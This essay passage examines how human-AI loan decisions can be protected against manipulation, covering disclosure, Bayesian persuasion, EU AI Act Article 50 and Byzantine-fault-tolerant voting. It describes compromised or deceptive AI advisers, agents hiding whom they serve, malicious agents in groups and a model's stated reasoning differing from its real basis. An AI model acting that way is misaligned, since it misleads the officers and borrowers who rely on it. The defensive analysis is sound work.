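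Labels should matter more when the false impression is about who is speaking. Jonathan Lebed's readers believed that 200 people agreed with him. If 200 accounts recommend a borrower and each carries an AI label, the officer has good reason to doubt that she is seeing 200 opinions. She would learn more from labels that named each account's owner, because she could then count the separate parties behind the accounts.

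### Reasons, confidence and track records

An adviser's explanations don't reliably help an officer reject bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their decisions. Adding explanations didn't improve them further than showing the AI's confidence did, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

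Bansal and colleagues used systems far less fluent than today's, but later results suggest that better writing has not solved the problem. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 study, quiz participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when they relied on the explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with an assistant that gave reasons against its own answer when users trusted it too much. This may have worked better because a reason against the answer gives users something to investigate, while they are more likely to stop checking after reading a reason for it.

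An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than making the decision alone. If the adviser supports its claim that the baker's revenue fell in March by pointing to the line in her bank statement, the officer can check it in seconds. But the officer would have to assess the whole business to check a claim that the baker's business model is robust. An attacker who controls the adviser will prefer reasons that are hard to check.

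The reason a model gives for a rating may be accurate without being what produced the rating. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to how it decided, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning.

Discussion with other people may be a better check on an AI's advice than the AI's own explanation. In Natali, Marconi and colleagues' *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, 46 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant that gave reasons for every answer. The assistant was right on the first nine puzzles, then wrong on six of the last ten. Students in groups relied on it less than students who worked alone. There were only six groups, though. Everyone also saw the assistant's reasons, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

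An adviser's stated confidence is easier to test than its reasons. If it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred recommendations, about ninety should be right. The bank can check this if it keeps the forecasts and waits to see who repays.

A good track record can still mislead. An adviser that was right on all 900 easy files and on 50 of 100 hard ones can truthfully report 95% accuracy. But on the hard files, where the officer needs help, its advice is no better than a coin toss. She therefore needs separate accuracy figures for files like the one in front of her, from someone who did not choose which cases to count.

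### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

A supplier that earns a fee on every loan could disclose the fee. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid more for high guesses gave more biased advice when the guesser knew about their incentive than when it was secret. The guessers made some allowance for the bias, but not enough, so the disclosure left them worse off.

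Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest might exaggerate. He may feel free to do so because he has warned his client, and he may want to offset the discount he expects the client to apply to his advice. The second reason resembles the spiral of exaggeration and discounting in Crawford and Sobel's model.

An invented example shows how disclosure can backfire. Suppose the right loan for the baker is €50,000. An adviser with a secret fee recommends €60,000 and the officer agrees, so she lends €10,000 too much. If the fee is public, the adviser recommends €70,000. The officer deducts €8,000 to allow for the fee and lends €62,000, which is €12,000 too much. If the adviser had still recommended €60,000, the same deduction would have led her to lend €52,000, close to the right amount.

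The jar experiment involved human advisers, and an AI system may not exaggerate for the same reasons. But a supplier could produce the same result by retraining its AI adviser on the size of the loans that officers approve. Once officers began discounting its recommendations because of the fee, the retraining would reward the adviser for making higher ones.

Disclosure is more useful to someone who can refuse the adviser. The officer has to use the one the bank has bought, so she can only guess how to correct its advice. The people who buy the system can choose a supplier with no fee or refuse to pay a fee, so they should be told about it before they sign the contract.

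### An honest investigation that steers

Fully disclosing a method doesn't prevent manipulation either, even if nobody lies and the listener reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses an investigation, tells the judge exactly how it works, and must report whatever it finds.

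An investigation that always revealed the truth would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one. He chooses a method that gives the result "guilty" for all the guilty defendants and for a share $x$ of the innocent ones. After that result, the judge calculates the chance of guilt as

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result "guilty"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}.$$

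The judge convicts if an implicated defendant's probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so $x$, the chance that the method implicates an innocent defendant, can be as high as 3/7. Of 100 defendants, the method then implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Under her rule, the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that half of them are innocent.

No honest method could produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are guilty.

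| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The last column matters most to a defender. The prosecutor's investigation gives the judge real information, but she makes exactly as many mistakes as she would without it, so all the benefit goes to the prosecutor.

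A supplier could do the same to a bank. Suppose 30% of applicants would repay, and the bank lends whenever repayment is at least as likely as default. The supplier documents a test that passes everyone who would repay and three in seven of those who would default. The bank understands the documentation and lends to the 60% of applicants who pass, half of whom default. An audit for false statements would not detect the manipulation, because the documentation is accurate.

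A test can steer a decision even when its method is open, because whoever designs the test decides which differences it will reveal. The officer would have to ask why the test doesn't separate the good applicants from three in seven of the bad ones, and whether a better test was available.

Unlike most real persuaders, the prosecutor may not run several investigations in secret and report only the one he likes. A supplier free to do this could mislead the bank further, though the bank would then have a reason to distrust the result.

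The judge can also defend herself by demanding stronger evidence. If she could bind herself to convict only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best method would produce about 33 convictions. Wrongful convictions would fall from 30 to about 3, because a vague investigation would no longer be enough to convict. She would have to announce the rule before he designs the investigation.

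### What openness costs

Publishing a rule helps the judge because the prosecutor can't fake his evidence, but an applicant who can fake evidence will use the published rule to decide what to forge. Suppose the bank announces that it approves loans at 70 points and that a letter from a major customer is worth 10. An applicant with 64 points can see that one forged letter will be enough and he needn't alter the tax return, which the bank is more likely to verify. Without the published weights, he would have to guess or submit trial applications, as Libicki imagined.

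Keeping a bank's scoring rule secret does little to stop attackers from working it out through trial applications. Secrecy also keeps the baker from contesting mistakes and outside researchers from finding flaws before an attacker does. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works and have tried to make it safe anyway. A bank can come close to that standard by scoring evidence that is hard to fake, because then the main way for an applicant who knows the rule to raise her score is to become a better borrower.

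When the evidence is easy to fake, the bank could still tell applicants what kinds of evidence it considers and why it refused them, while keeping the exact weights private. It could also disclose that it rechecks some files without saying which ones. This is probably a reasonable compromise, but it gives applicants less than full transparency.

Long explanations have drawbacks for the officer too, because they take time to read and every extra sentence gives a compromised adviser another chance to persuade her.

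### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act legally requires some of these disclosures. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception | Applies from |
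|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system | It is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Inform the people exposed to them | Some law enforcement uses | 2 August 2026 |
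| Deployers that publish deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is artificial | For text, human review with editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for marking comes from the "AI Omnibus", a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the transition period for marking is now over. The amendments also made a much bigger change, described in Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by postponing the rules for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 26(11) will then require a bank to tell the baker that it used such a system in deciding on her loan. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face the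 lower of the two.

The marks are mainly for machines to read, so a loan officer needs software to find them. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to combine digitally signed information about a file's origin with a hidden watermark, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*. A screenshot can remove the signed information. In text, the watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, and Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reports that rewriting the text or translating it into another language and back can erase it. The loan officer therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unmarked letter. A mark doesn't prove fraud either, since the baker may have used a chatbot to write an honest business plan.

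For joint decisions, the larger gap is that Article 50 doesn't require the adviser to disclose its evidence, reasons, accuracy or supplier's fee to the officer. It mostly covers the fact that an AI system is involved, which she already knows. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to inform people about AI interaction doesn't even apply to background systems whose output users can see but which they can't interact with.

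### Dealings between AI agents

The Act does not use the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, but the guidelines discuss agents at length. An agent that books, negotiates or buys must disclose to the people it deals with that it is an AI system and whom it acts for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with a person, it must design the agent to disclose both facts wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Naming the principal could reveal that five apparently independent agents work for one seller.

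The duty does not cover exchanges between AI systems if the output isn't meant to reach a person. The Commission also exempts communication purely between IT systems from the marking duty, as GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* notes. Article 50 therefore doesn't require a seller's agent to identify itself to a buyer's agent when persuading it to accept a worse offer.

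The buyer regains some protection when her agent reports back. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps such as authorisation, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. If the buyer learns before approving a purchase that her agent relied on other systems, she can ask which ones and whose they were. If she has authorised the agent in advance to buy anything below a certain price, she may not check until after it has paid.

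The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A fraudster won't build an agent that discloses whom it works for, but the rules can still help indirectly if honest agents identify themselves so consistently that people and other agents become suspicious of those that don't.

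## Independent checks and resistant decision rules

Disclosure rules do little against a member that lies about whom it works for. Other defences still work when a member is dishonest or deceived. They either test its claims against something it doesn't control or limit how much it can influence the decision.

### Checking the source and the story

Cybenko and colleagues proposed several such checks, most of which they had not yet built. The first authenticates the source. If Internet Wire had accepted only digitally signed releases, Jakob could not have passed his off as Emulex's. But a signature only shows who sent a message, and the accountant who left out the departing customer could still have put a genuine signature on his report. A second check scores how often a source has been right, over many trials and with different users. Such scores take time to build, and someone who plans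 to deceive can first earn a good one by being accurate.

The third check compares new information with an expected course of events. If a weather station reports something far from both past records and the forecast, its users should hesitate before acting. Cybenko and colleagues noticed that this check can miss a series of small deviations. They compare such a series to the plot of a good mystery, in which each twist is close enough to what the reader expects to be believable, but the twists together lead to a conclusion far from the truth.

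Suppose the bank's software flags any borrower whose reported monthly revenue differs by more than 5% from the month before. A borrower whose real revenue stays at €20,000 reports growth of 4% every month. After a year he is reporting €32,000 without having been flagged, because the software compares each false figure with the previous false figure.

The bank could instead compare the reports with a fixed outside reference, such as tax records, or add up the changes between reports. Honest ups and downs partly cancel out. If they are independent and typically about 4% in size, twelve of them add up to roughly 14% up or down (4 × √12), whereas the fraudster's twelve changes add up to 48%. He could still escape notice by inflating his figures more slowly, but the fraud would then take longer or gain him less.

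Cybenko and colleagues suggest looking for collusion when there are several sources. Their hypothetical tool would place each message in a stock forum on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", then flag messages far from the average and suspiciously tight clusters. An investigator might similarly wonder about witnesses who all report exactly the same height and weight for a suspect. Jonathan Lebed's 200 nearly identical messages would have stood out.

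In 2003, Cybenko and colleagues knew of no software that could do this. A language model can now place messages on such a scale, but it can also write 200 messages that differ in style, detail and enthusiasm. Honest people may also form a cluster because they have all read the same press release, and a tool that flags anyone far from the average would flag the one person who had checked the facts. A cluster is therefore worth checking for a common origin, but it does not by itself justify discarding what its members say.

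### Finding a number despite a lie

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough, because each answer can halve the possibilities and $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. If the person may lie once, the questioner could ask each question three times and believe the majority, which takes 60 questions. If she instead asks each question twice, and a third time only when the two answers differ, she needs at most 41, because once she has caught the lie she can trust every other answer.

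Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that the best strategy needs only 25. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a shorter proof. To see why 24 questions are too few, count the possible sequences of answers. With $q$ questions, each number can produce $q+1$ sequences, one without a lie and $q$ with a lie in one place. Two numbers must never produce the same sequence, so a million numbers require

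$$10^6\,(q+1) \le 2^q.$$

For $q=24$ the left side is 25 million and the right side about 16.8 million. For $q=25$ they are 26 million and about 33.6 million.

The strategy starts with 20 questions, one about each binary digit of the number. This leaves 21 candidates, one that fits every answer and 20 that each fit all but one. If the true number is one of those 20, the lie has already been told and the remaining answers will be true. If it is the one that fits every answer, the lie may still come in any of the last five answers or not at all, which makes six possibilities. That gives 26 possibilities in total, and five answers can distinguish up to 32. Osthus and Watkinson show how to choose questions that divide the 26 evenly enough to find the number with the five remaining questions.

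The saving comes from asking questions whose answers constrain one another, so that a lie in one answer conflicts with truthful answers to the others. Pelc (2002) connects such games to error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over a noisy line in the same way. Similarly, a loan officer can ask the baker about her revenue, her sales tax and how much flour she buys, which have to fit together, instead of asking her three times what she earns.

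The game's guarantee does not carry over to ordinary discussion, however. In the game, the questioner chooses every question and knows in advance how many lies to expect, whereas a manipulator can pick the subject, lie as often as he likes, and forge figures that agree with each other. If the number of lies is unlimited, no number of questions is enough. Cybenko and colleagues doubted that the model would help against the attacks they had documented, but thought it could suit a fixed series of exchanges, such as a negotiation.

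### Agreement despite liars

A group has a further problem if a liar can tell different members different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine generals around a city who communicate by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but he or any of them may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey him.

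Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But a loyal second lieutenant who had been told to retreat would have to retreat for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

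With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, agreement despite $f$ liars requires at least $3f+1$ members, which means four for one liar and seven for two. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each simulate a third of that group and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

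Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. Lieutenants can then show each other the orders they received, which exposes a commander who signed two different ones. At the bank, signed recommendations would similarly expose an adviser that told one officer to approve a loan and another to refuse it.

The proof assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, that members notice when a message is missing, and that loyal members follow the procedure exactly. Open discussion breaks several of these conditions. If one person runs five accounts, the group has five liars and needs 16 members, but its members may not know this. An officer who sincerely repeats a false claim has the same effect as a traitor. Members may also agree on something false, because a commander who tells everyone the same lie satisfies the rules.

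Lamport and colleagues suggest that generals combine their own observations by majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case neither choice is clearly bad. The rule works well if the loyal generals have observed the enemy separately, but it offers much less protection if they have all read the same forged report.

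Experiments with AI agents also suggest that separate evidence matters more than the number of liars. In the number game from *Can AI Agents Agree?*, only 41.6% of runs without a liar ended in a valid agreement. Liars mostly prevented agreement and rarely produced a wrong one, but they were instructed to prevent it, so this is weak evidence about an attacker who wants a particular answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a far better result on school mathematics, where groups could tolerate six malicious members out of seven. The two results are compatible because an agent can solve a math problem itself but cannot check an arbitrary number. The $3f+1$ limit concerns members whose only information is one another's messages.

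Groups can also limit the influence of extreme opinions. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts a family of rules in which members discard the most extreme values they receive before averaging. If the honest members all say 0 and a manipulator says 1, they discard the 1 and stay at 0. When honest members disagree, the manipulator can still shift their answers within the range of that disagreement. Each receiver also judges how much confidence an answer deserves, since a liar can claim to be certain. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) removes the leader, whose position would give a manipulator the most control, and has several evaluators score the proposed answers independently.

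### Judgement before advice

People can protect their judgement by forming it before they see the AI system's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, and had to decide, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

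| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people would still have done much better on those questions without the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer is better than waiting for it.

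Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, which suggests that forcing protected people from some bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% chose the right ingredient with forcing and 72% without it. On those figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy once the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on a small difference that may be due to chance, but it explains why a precaution can look useless in normal operation and still help during an attack.

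Later experiments mostly support this. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own lesson decisions before seeing the AI's recommendations copied fewer of the misleading ones. Deciding first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people's judgments of legal cases were closer to what the testimony indicated if they decided before seeing incorrect AI support. When the support was correct, deciding first appeared to make them less accurate in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in a larger one.

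Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may have a greater downside for experts. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes studies in which experts who decided first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. But deciding first need not take longer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's spent no more time on the task.

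People should also be able to answer "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned nothing, people with AI access answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI. If a loan officer writes "can't tell from this file" before she opens the AI's recommendation, there is at least a record that the file didn't settle the matter.

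### Keeping weight on the first judgement

An initial judgement gives little protection if people abandon it as soon as they hear the advice. In the DeGroot example, honest members who started at 0 and gave a tenth of their attention to a manipulator eventually joined him at 1. If they instead keep a permanent weight of one half on their first judgement, as the Friedkin-Johnsen model allows, they settle where

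$$x = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5\,(0.1 + 0.9x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 0.09.$$

The manipulator now moves them less than a tenth of the way, but the rule equally limits the influence of a stubborn member who is right.

| Weight on first judgement | Where the others settle | Their error if the truth is 0 | Their error if the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
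| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

People already partly resist advice. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, earlier research found that they usually move only about a third of the way towards advice, when moving halfway would be more accurate. This habit protects them from bad advisers, but it also makes them less accurate than they could be when the adviser is good.

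The best way to reduce this drawback is to treat evidence differently from opinion. A committee could let members change their first judgement freely if they can name a fact they have checked, but only slightly if they have learned only that somebody disagrees. The colleague from the risk department could then change everyone's mind by producing the original accounts, but a manipulator could not do so just by repeating himself.

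### Votes from different systems

A majority vote can correct mistakes if the voters make different ones. Suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Three identical copies of one system always vote together, so they stay at 80%. If three systems vote identically on half the files and independently on the rest, they reach 84.8%.

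One compromised voter changes the picture considerably.

| Independent voters, each 80% accurate | All honest | One always votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% |

With three voters, a single traitor makes the vote less accurate than one honest voter alone. The bank needs five voters to get back above 80% accuracy. The voters should also come from different developers, though they may still share some weaknesses, and they should work from different documents. One system could assess the accounts the baker submits while another uses records the bank gets directly from the tax office. Both should vote before seeing each other's answers, because a system that sees the other's answer may conform to it instead of judging independently.

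The bank can also change how many votes it requires. Suppose a compromised agent approves every application, and two honest voters each independently catch 80% of fraudulent ones. A majority rule lets a fraudulent application through if either honest voter misses it, which happens 36% of the time. A unanimous rule lets it through only if both miss it, which happens 4% of the time. But if all three voters are honest and each approves 80% of good applications, unanimity approves only 51% of them, compared with 90% under majority rule. Unanimity makes more sense for large payments that the bank can't reverse. It also refuses fewer good applications if a split vote leads to further investigation instead of an automatic refusal.

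### Training people and models to resist

Inoculation prepares people for manipulation by showing them weakened examples of a technique, such as false urgency or invented agreement, and explaining how it works. Because people learn the technique, not just the facts about one false claim, they may recognise it in a new setting. The protection tends to fade without reminders, so a bank would have to repeat the training.

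A plain warning requires less effort from people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI system. In the first, information about the system's error rate reduced mistakes, and in the second, a general warning did too. In the third, people who had received a general warning still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but they repeated its bias less when they later worked alone. A warning may thus improve someone's later judgement without protecting the decision she makes with the AI's help, in which case it would not stop an attacker who needs her to approve only one decision.

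Warnings can also do harm when nobody is attacking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups running on the larger of the two models reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their instructions didn't mention liars, but in 59.1% when the instructions said there might be some, although every agent was honest.

Models need training to resist bad persuasion while still accepting good persuasion, which Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues have worked on. Suppose an agent answers 100 two-way questions, gets 70 right, and then hears a colleague argue for the other answer every time. Its score stays at 70 if it never changes its answer and falls to 30 if it always does. If it keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones, it finishes with 63 + 18 = 81, but a test that measured only resistance would still rank it below an agent that never changes its answer.

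Unlike a person, a model doesn't forget its training between conversations, though an update may change its behavior. But an attacker can keep trying new arguments until one works, as with prompt injection.

### Time, and attackers who adapt

Most independent checks take longer than a provisional judgement. Cybenko and colleagues point out that news services compete to be first, which conflicts with verifying a story. In the Emulex case, most of the damage happened within 16 minutes. Time pressure also increases reliance on an adviser, as in the model by Fan and colleagues, so an attacker who can't pass a check may invent a deadline to make someone skip it.

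For this reason, a claim of urgency shouldn't exempt a decision from checking. If the bank really has to act at once, it can make a smaller, reversible commitment, such as releasing part of a loan. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading in a company's shares until its news is clear.

Attackers adapt to every other rule as well. If officers judge the file before seeing the recommendation, the attacker can focus on the file. If the committee discards extreme opinions, he can stay within the normal range, and if the bank adds up small deviations, he can make them smaller. These adaptations usually make the attack harder or less effective, because he has to tell smaller lies, control more accounts or wait longer. A defence can therefore be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can get around it.

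Random checks are harder to plan around. Suppose the bank investigates a random tenth of its files, phoning customers on numbers it looked up itself, and detects every forgery among them. A fraudster who submits 20 forged applications then has only a 12% chance of escaping every check ($0.9^{20}$). But a single forged application has a 90% chance of escaping, so the bank should investigate every loan it could not afford to lose.
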